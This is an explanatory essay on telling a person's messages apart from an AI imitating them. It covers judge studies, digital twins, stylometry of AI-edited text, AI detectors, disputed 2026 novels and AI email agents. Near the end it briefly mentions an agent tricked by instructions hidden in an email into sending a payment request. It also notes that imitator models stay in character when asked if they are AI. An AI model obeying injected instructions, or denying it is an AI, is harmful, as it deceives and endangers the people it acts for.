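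The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers did not, and clearly preferred the replies of a model that had access to old messages but no fine-tuning, the kind of imitator the friends ranked lowest. Without the friends' knowledge of how this person chats, the strangers chose the reply that sounded like a reasonable person with the right background.

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat and that looking up old messages helped most with opinions. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the right tone, while a model without fine-tuning named *The Lord of the Rings*, which it had found in the archive, but sounded less like the volunteer. The best imitators used both methods. Overlap in wording with the real replies, a cruder measure, kept increasing as the researchers gave the combined imitator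 up to about eight years of history.

These results are fragile because they come from one volunteer and seven friends. The statistical tests also treat every ranking as independent, although each judge made many, so the reported certainty is too high.

People who know the target mainly through published or official writing seem to do only moderately well. In a field experiment by Choudhury (2024), employees read answers from their chief executive and from an AI trained on the executive's past communications, and correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with GPT-3, trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Twenty-five experts on his work saw his answer alongside four from the model and picked the real one 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Both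 experiments used models that are now old.

Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers with graduate training in creative writing two excerpts, one by a model and one by an expert human writer, and asked which was closer to a famous author's style. The readers strongly favoured the human's excerpt when the model had only been prompted (an odds ratio of 0.16 for choosing the AI's), but strongly favoured the AI's when the model had been fine-tuned on the author's books (8.16). The famous author had written neither excerpt, so the result shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a skilled human imitator, but not that readers would be unable to tell its excerpt from the author's own.

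### Questions the archive does not answer

An archive of messages helps with opinions only if the target expressed them there. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and preferences. The real people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 further studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular news article.

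| What the model knew about the person | Correlation with the person's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.20 | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.15 | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.734 |
| No model, random answers | 0.00 | 0.629 |

The correlation measures how well the twins reproduced the differences between people, with 1 as a perfect match. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Compared with using only details such as age, sex, income and politics, the long questionnaire improved the correlation a little and barely improved accuracy. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the data, and the highest correlation with any set-up was 0.23.

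If Ruth's brother asks about something she has never put in writing, an imitator will therefore tend to answer as a typical woman of her age and politics would. That answer can still be right, since most people are typical on most questions. The twins varied less than the people they stood for on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so an imitator should be easiest to catch on matters where Ruth is unusual. The result counts less heavily against imitators because even the real Ruth, like the chess players, would not match herself perfectly, and because a questionnaire may reveal less about somebody than ten years of messages.

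### Whether judges notice over-competence

Judges complain about excess polish. Shi and colleagues found that the prompted models wrote overly polished, professional prose, and that their constant enthusiasm gave them away even when they used the right personal details. One of the friends in the Personal Imitation Game noticed a message that "felt like a big wrap-up paragraph" because it answered everyone at once.

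Judges rarely gave excess skill or knowledge as a reason for identifying the AI. Shi and colleagues' judges mainly reported wrong or missing personal knowledge, wrong style and poor conversational flow. Wellyanto and colleagues sorted the signs that players used into twelve categories covering style, personality and biography, none of them about ability. When friends commented on how capably the system behaved, they found it less proactive than the man it imitated and noted that it didn't push back when someone called it incompetent.

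The topics probably explain much of this. A question like whether a hot dog is a sandwich gives a digital twin little chance to show too much expertise. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a right answer, unlike the people they represented, so asking such questions could have helped judges tell them apart.

Jones and Bergen come closest to testing this. Only 12% of their games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, yet verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One interrogator picked a witness as the human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Westwood's survey agent feigned ignorance when told to, so a better prompt would probably weaken this sign. A friend has an advantage over a stranger here because the friend knows what Ruth in particular doesn't know.

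Friends also noticed that the imitation was overdone. They mentioned too many emojis, the phrase "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and "let's gooooo" near the start of a chat, though the target often saved it for the end. Jamie Starbuck made the same kinds of mistake when he imitated his wife's use of semicolons. The prompt told Gemini not to repeat messages, but this was not enough to stop the repetition.

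### Style against shared knowledge

Judges rely most on style, which is also what imitators copy best. Of the seven friends who picked the system over the man himself, five said they had relied on style. Style was also the most common reason judges gave in Jones and Bergen's games, at 27%.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people each question another participant and GPT-5.2, in Finnish, without knowing which was which. The judges gave a verdict and a reason after every question. Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts on a scale from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right), where 0 is chance.

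| What the verdict relied on | Share of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, typos and grammar | 33% | −0.35 |
| Memories, tastes, feelings and other signs of a personal self | 41% | 0.14 |
| Known limits and habits of AI models | 13% | 0.29 |
| Evidence of being in a physical place | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as proof that a witness was human. Judges who had asked personal questions at least once were less confident in their final verdict, although such questions worked better. The judges and witnesses were strangers, so a judge who asked about a childhood memory could not check the answer, which may be why personal questions helped only a little.

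In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, questions about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, consistently exposed the imitators, as did questions about where the person was at that moment or what was happening there. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that questions about the weather were among the least useful. This may be because a stranger has to accept any plausible answer about the weather, while a friend may know that the person is in Leeds and that it's snowing there.

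Shi and colleagues attribute the success of these questions to the models' lack of current information. Their models did lack it, but that limit isn't lasting, since Jones and Bergen put recent news in the prompt and today's agents can search the web. Ruth's whereabouts are harder to find out, unless the imitator can read her calendar or runs on her phone.

Shared memories don't go out of date in the same way. In the Personal Imitation Game, one friend recognized the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange but didn't refer to the trip. Wellyanto and colleagues report that it seldom invented facts but also rarely used true ones, even when the archive contained them. Their rules helped the system by banning questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game trivial.

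Such a question works only if the friend knows the answer and the imitator can't find it. These conditions are in tension. People who text Ruth every day are better at recognizing her style, but more of what they share with her is in the messages an intruder would steal. A question about something she and her brother discussed only in person is safer.

Ruth can also forget. Suppose she would remember the birthday present 80% of the time, and an imitator with no record of it would guess right 5% of the time. A right answer is then 16 times as probable from Ruth as from the imitator, and a wrong answer is 4.75 times as probable from the imitator as from Ruth (0.95/0.20). If the imitator has a 50% chance of finding the present mentioned in an old message, its success rate rises to about 52%, and a right answer is only 1.5 times as probable from Ruth.

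Shared knowledge can help judges tell a person who used AI from an AI imitating that person, which style and excess skill can't do. If Ruth has a chatbot write her reply to a friend, the wording will look like a machine's, but she can still give the chatbot details that she and her friend both know, such as a gift. No study has yet randomly assigned friends to judge by style or by shared knowledge, so comparisons of the two rely on strangers' verdicts and interviews with friends.

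### AI systems as judges

People also miss signs that are present in the text. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models read short stories about deception or misunderstanding and explain what a character was thinking. Judges then saw one human and one AI answer to the same story and had to find the human one or the AI one. More than 3,800 people took part.

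People trying to pick out the human answer had a sensitivity of 1.10 when the AI answers came from GPT-4 and 0.27 when they came from GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as a judge. A simple statistical model that used traits such as length, typos and punctuation could separate GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5% of the time, so most people were failing to use the available evidence. However, the models were not imitating one particular person, and the judges had no reference sample.

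In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. GPTZero did best, correctly identifying the human in 89% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Language models acting as judges did well when the AI had no persona, but worse when it had one.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
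|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The people who had held the chats | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona that misled the people also misled the language models, but it had little effect on GPTZero. However, when the machine was ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, GPTZero got only 59% of the pairs right, while both language models got all of them right. The automated judges were newer than the AI systems in the conversations, so they may have seen similar text in training and could do worse against models of their own generation.

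An AI judge of Ruth's messages would also need to know how Ruth writes. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave GPT-4o a 500-word passage by a human and two continuations, one by the same author and one by a model imitating the style. The paper compared GPT-4o's choices with those of a style embedding, which picked the continuation closer to the original passage.

| Text | GPT-4o as judge | Style embedding |
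|---|---|---|
| All six kinds, against GPT-4o's imitations | 68% | 82% |
| All six kinds, against Llama's imitations | 85% | 81% |
| Fiction, against GPT-4o's imitations | 96% | 70% |
| Academic articles, against GPT-4o's imitations | 73% | 55% |
| Podcast transcripts, against GPT-4o's imitations | 33% | 100% |

The high score on fiction may be partly due to memory, because the novels and stories came from Project Gutenberg and GPT-4o had probably seen many of them in training. The podcast result is more worrying for anyone who wants to check a disputed text message, which is closer to speech than to a novel. The judge chose the imitation two times out of three, perhaps because it mistook the untidiness of real speech for a machine's errors.

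An AI judge's stated reasons are not a safe substitute for a reliable verdict. Zhao and colleagues compared judges' explanations with the features that predicted their choices, and found that GPT-5's explanations matched only partly. People's explanations matched better, even though their choices were worse.

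## AI-assisted writing and disputed texts in real use

In most experiments on imitation, a text comes from either the target or a machine, but ordinary correspondence often mixes the two, because people ask chatbots to draft, correct or polish messages they send in their own names. This weakens the over-competence test more than any skilled imitator does, because sudden fluency in Ruth's emails will usually mean only that she has started using a writing assistant.

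The test would keep some of its value if a message that Ruth wrote and a chatbot polished looked different from one that a machine wrote from scratch.

### Polished by a machine, or written by one

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 texts generated by eight open models and 273,420 AI edits of human texts. The material came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, and answers and stories on Reddit. Three of the models produced the edits by revising 1,000 human texts under 31 instructions, from correcting grammar to adding detail, each at three strengths. Shan and colleagues reduced every text to 14 measurements and trained a simple classifier on them.

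The classifier told human from generated text 92% of the time. Vocabulary variety and entropy were the most useful measurements across nearly all models and genres. Both were higher in machine text, as Zeng and Nini had found in GPT-4o's imitations. An imitator probably can't remove these differences by adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. When Shan and colleagues varied it from 0.3 to 1.0 for one model, accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. The classifier was less accurate on some models, with 79% for the largest of OpenAI's open models, 82% for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 mini.

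Editing, by contrast, raised vocabulary variety only slightly and lowered entropy slightly. The biggest change was a drop in the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. The average drop was about three times as large as its variation from text to text. However, an investigator who has only the polished version of Ruth's message can't measure this drop. The classifier also processed one version at a time, and it had trouble separating edited texts from human ones. The table gives its AUROC beside that of EditLens, a neural network built to estimate how much AI has edited a text.

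| Comparison | 14 measurements | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human against generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited against generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human against AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The 0.98 in the middle row would help separate AI help from AI imitation if honest people only edited with AI and imitators only generated text with it. But Ruth may give a chatbot three points and sign whatever it writes, and an imitator who has her old emails may ask a model to edit one of them. The measurements can indicate how a text was produced, but not who asked for it. Shan and colleagues also tested only three editing models, on fairly long English documents, so the figures may not hold for a short message.

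### How much of the author survives

When asked to "improve" a text, AI models often come closer to rewriting it. In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit, written recollections and oral histories. Van Nuenen asked each model to improve every story, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice.

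All three models shifted each of van Nuenen's 13 style measures in the same direction. When asked only to improve a story, they cut contractions by 31% and used 67% more commas, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. One writer's "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9".

Van Nuenen then matched each improved story to the most similar of the 300 originals, using word length and the variety of letter sequences. This found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. A method based on common words gave similar results. The test is crude because it measures how varied a writer's letter sequences are, but not which ones the writer prefers. It also lacks a second, unedited story by each person, which would show how often the method works on unedited writing.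 A verifier such as LambdaG might find more of the right originals. Still, all three models were tested the same way, and GPT-5.4 clearly kept more of the author's style than the other two.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by only 32%. It worked better on what the models tend to add, such as emotional words, than on what they tend to remove. It reduced the drop in function words by only about 10% to 15%. So when a chatbot rewrites Ruth's message, it chooses many of the small words that stylometry relies on.

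The two studies differ on some details. Shan and colleagues' editors lowered the share of content words, while van Nuenen's models raised it. Vocabulary variety barely changed in the first study but rose by half in the second, which used a different measure. Open models revising abstracts and encyclopedia articles may behave differently from commercial models revising Reddit confessions. Because the results differ, an investigator can't yet rely on one signature of AI editing.

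People can also try to put their own style back. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Participants wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft until it sounded like them, taking at least two minutes. Baumler and colleagues measured style with LUAR, the network that Gupta and Ishihara used on imitations of Amazon reviewers.

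Editing moved the drafts towards each person's unassisted style by about half a standard deviation, and more towards that person's style than towards other people's. But the edited drafts were still about 1.4 standard deviations closer to machine text than to their editors' own writing. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than their editors' unassisted writing. Typos and unusual punctuation were among the changes that brought a draft closer to its editor's style, much as blunders help to identify a chess player.

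The participants did not notice the remaining gap, rating the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future when personal style mattered. Ruth could therefore sincerely say that a message sounds like her even though a verifier rejects it, just as LUAR rejected most AI imitations of the Amazon reviewers.

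The true gap may be smaller than the measured one, because participants did different tasks alone and with AI, and style varies between tasks such as writing a eulogy and writing an apology. Participants also invented the details and never sent the texts, and they might have edited more carefully if they had been writing to a real person.

### Reference samples that go out of date

If many people write this way, ordinary human writing should gradually change. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, looked for this change in 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, written between spring 2021 and autumn 2025. The students chose from the same four datasets every term, so the topics stayed the same.

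Colando and colleagues measured 66 features of each text, such as the rates of first-person pronouns and passive verbs. They then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of features that best separate known groups, on student reports from 2021 and 2022, academic prose by four language models, and articles by professional statisticians from before ChatGPT. The method correctly classified 99.5% of the texts held back for testing. They then placed student reports from 2024 and 2025 on the same scale.

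Very few of the later reports looked entirely machine-written. Most had moved part of the way towards the writing of both the models and the professionals. The table shows the method's average estimate of the probability that a section belonged with the older student reports.

| Part of the report | 2021–2022 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth (introduction) | 33% | 27% |
| Middle fifth (methods) | 97% | 94% |
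| Last fifth (discussion) | 75% | 61% |

The changes in individual features were easier to see. The rate of participles such as "analyzing" rose by 0.93 standard deviations. If the rates follow a bell curve, the average later report used them at a higher rate than about 82% of the earlier ones. Colando and colleagues listed the 97 verbs that the four models used most, and found that 39 became significantly more common in student reports and four became less common. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, in a body of text only about 15% larger. "Underscore" went from no uses to 35, so fewer than one in twenty of the 758 later reports can have contained it.

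The professional style seems to have been a by-product. The students used more of the features typical of language models and fewer of the features most typical of the statisticians, such as "be" as the main verb.

The study compares successive groups of students rather than following individuals over time, so it can't show whether a given student pasted in a chatbot's sentences or picked up its habits from reading them. If Ruth pastes, she has two styles and the investigator needs samples of both to verify her writing, whereas habits she has absorbed will turn up even in a note she writes by hand. The drift may also reverse. In a study by Mak and Walasek, cited by Colando and colleagues, British psychology students' use of eight words associated with ChatGPT rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and then fell in 2025, perhaps because students were hiding their use of AI.

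Either kind of change makes an old reference sample misleading, and it can favour the imitator. Suppose that Ruth used "tmrw" in half of her messages a few years ago. She now puts half of her messages through a chatbot that spells the word out, so her rate has dropped to 25%. An imitator trained on her old messages uses it 40% of the time, which is ten percentage points from her old rate, while Ruth herself is now 25 points from it. If 25 of 100 new messages contain "tmrw", as one would expect from the real Ruth, that result is about 3,300 times more probable under the imitator's rate than under her old one. Collecting more of her new messages would make the wrong answer look more certain.

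A recent sample is more up to date, but a chatbot may have written some of the messages in it, and if somebody got into the account months ago, the imitator may have written others. Messages from before late 2022 are almost certainly human, but they are the most out of date.

### Four disputed novels

Book publishing has had several public disputes over AI authorship in 2026, some involving a great deal of money. In these cases the named writer claims to have written the text and others say that a machine wrote it, whereas in an impersonation dispute the named person denies writing it. The same kinds of evidence come up in both.

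In March, readers on social media claimed that AI had written most of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the book in Britain. The company behind the AI detector Pangram estimated that about 78% of the book was AI-generated. Ballard denies writing with AI and says that an editor used it to revise an earlier, self-published version, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American magazine *WIRED*. No public evidence has settled the dispute. If the editor did use AI, the detector result and Ballard's denial could both be accurate.

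Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, attracted a two-book offer reported at more than two million dollars for his first crime novel, after an auction with fourteen bidders. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that people who had read the manuscript then began saying it looked like AI. His agent withdrew it on 29 July (allAfrica, *Tunisie*, 2026). Falade says he is innocent and has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. According to a SmarterArticles blog post, *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), the agency said that it had questioned him about AI before the sale, could no longer substantiate his answers, and had found that parts of his account had changed. The deal ended because of these doubts about his account, which do not establish whether the text was written by AI.

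The dispute over Thélyson Orélien came closest to being resolved. On 21 September, the day his novel about a Haitian refugee won a French book prize, an anonymous account on X announced that Pangram had attributed almost all the passages it tested to AI. Kahl (2026) reports in *The Author Who Never Used AI* that the account's owner soon identified himself as Samuel Fitoussi, a newspaper columnist. The novel lost its place in the running for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. Orélien called the allegations "slander and heresy", and his Canadian publisher, Boréal, at first stood by him.

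Boréal then collected all the working versions of the novel and hired an outside party to examine them. The analysis found "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents", the hidden information stored with a file, according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien and will not reprint the book (Glorieux-Stryckman, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author*, 2026). It also said it did not know how much AI he had used and would probably never know.

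In November a British publisher ran Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, through Pangram and raised concerns with her agent. Mertens had told the agent when they began working together that she had not used AI, and she responded to the concerns by producing eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. The agent dropped her anyway, citing "a significant question-mark over the novel", although publishers abroad had already bought it. Mertens denies the allegation and, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, also has research material to support her. Kathleen Schmidt, who reposted the agent's letter on Substack, asks why Pangram flagged the book when two other detectors did not. Detectors miss some AI text, so the two passes don't refute the flag, but a false positive by Pangram would produce the same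 results.

These suspicions had little to do with writing that seemed too good for its author. Nobody is reported to have argued that Falade or Mertens could not write so well, and it would have been hard to argue because a first novelist has no earlier novels for comparison. The suspicion came from readers' impressions of the style, a detector score, or both. Detector scores have also contributed to suspicion about much shorter texts, including the Pope's tweets. The news site Indicator tested the detector Pangram and found that slightly changing the word order in a short passage could reverse the verdict. It concluded that a detector should be one part of a broader investigation.

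Nobody has shown any of these four accusations to be false, and only Boréal says that it has confirmed one. But Falade lost his book deal and Mertens lost her agent before any finding, and an innocent writer would have faced the same consequences. If publishers screened several thousand honest manuscripts, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would lead to a few false accusations.

Chess has a clearer example of an accusation that the evidence contradicted. A former world champion cast doubt on Hikaru Nakamura's winning streak, but Chess.com, a third party, had a complete record of his moves. Novelists usually keep their own records, which their accusers also distrust.

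### What drafts and recordings can show

In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026), the publishing commentator Jane Friedman explains why Mertens's drafts did not clear her. A writer can load notes, plot plans and an unfinished manuscript into a chatbot, then ask it over many conversations to repair the plot or fix the pacing. Many people instead imagine that a writer who uses AI gets a novel from a single request. Working over many conversations leaves plenty of drafts, and good notes make the AI more useful.

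The argument can be put as a likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of novelists who used no AI can produce drafts, and 80% of those who did. Having drafts is then only about 1.2 times as probable for a novelist who used no AI, while lacking them is four times as probable for one who did (20% against 5%). Drafts can therefore hurt a writer more than they help, and Orélien's gave his publisher the evidence against him.

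An AI tag in a file's metadata indicates that an AI tool handled the file, but not which sentences the tool wrote, or whether it wrote any. Orélien says he finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, which could be true even if he used a chatbot on the manuscript five years later.

Dated drafts and messages are most useful when someone other than the writer has copies. If Orélien had emailed the 2019 draft to a friend, anyone could compare it with the published book, and a sentence that appears in both could not have come from ChatGPT. For a text begun after 2022, a similar email would show only that the words existed by a certain day. Falade's messages, if the recipients still have them, can show that he was working out the plot at the time, but not who chose the wording.

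Several companies now sell software that records a writer's typing and revisions, and some add cryptographic fingerprints and timestamps to prevent later changes to the record. Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, told *WIRED* that a user could retype AI text by hand or have a program fake the typing, according to 凤凰网. Spero sells a rival kind of evidence, but he is right. Writers also move between documents and dictate notes into their phones, so an honest record may have gaps that look suspicious. These recordings are therefore better at exposing a careless cheat who pastes in whole chapters than at clearing an honest writer.

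### When an agent uses the person's own account

A mail provider can often say which device logged in to an account, from where and when. These records can help detect a stranger using a stolen password, but they don't show who was holding the device. For example, the messages that Christopher Birks wrote as his wife came from her phone.

A digital signature is stronger in one respect, because the sender's software computes it from the message with a secret key, and any later change to the message makes the signature invalid. A valid signature shows that somebody or something with access to Ruth's key signed exactly these words, but it can't show who wrote them or whether Ruth had read them.

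Both records become less informative once Ruth lets an AI agent handle her email. Suppose the agent runs on her laptop, uses her account and can sign with her key, and a colleague receives an instruction to pay an invoice.

| What happened | Login from Ruth's laptop | Valid signature | Ruth approved this message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth typed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent drafted it and Ruth pressed send | Yes | Yes | Yes |
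| The agent sent it under a general instruction to deal with invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stranger tricked the agent with instructions hidden in an email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somebody at home used her unlocked laptop | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stranger used her stolen password on another computer | No | No | No |

The login and the signature expose only the last of these. The style of the message won't reliably distinguish the others, since an agent with access to years of Ruth's mail has all the material it needs to imitate her. It may also make few mistakes about her life, because it can read her calendar.

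The agent's log could separate some of the rows if it records what instruction the agent received, who gave it, and whether Ruth confirmed the message before it went out. The log has to be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can change it. Even a perfect log would not settle the third row. Ruth gave the agent authority over invoices in general and never saw this one, whereas the arbitrators in the Yukos case had at least adopted the text they signed. Whether the message counts as hers depends on how far the agent's authority went.
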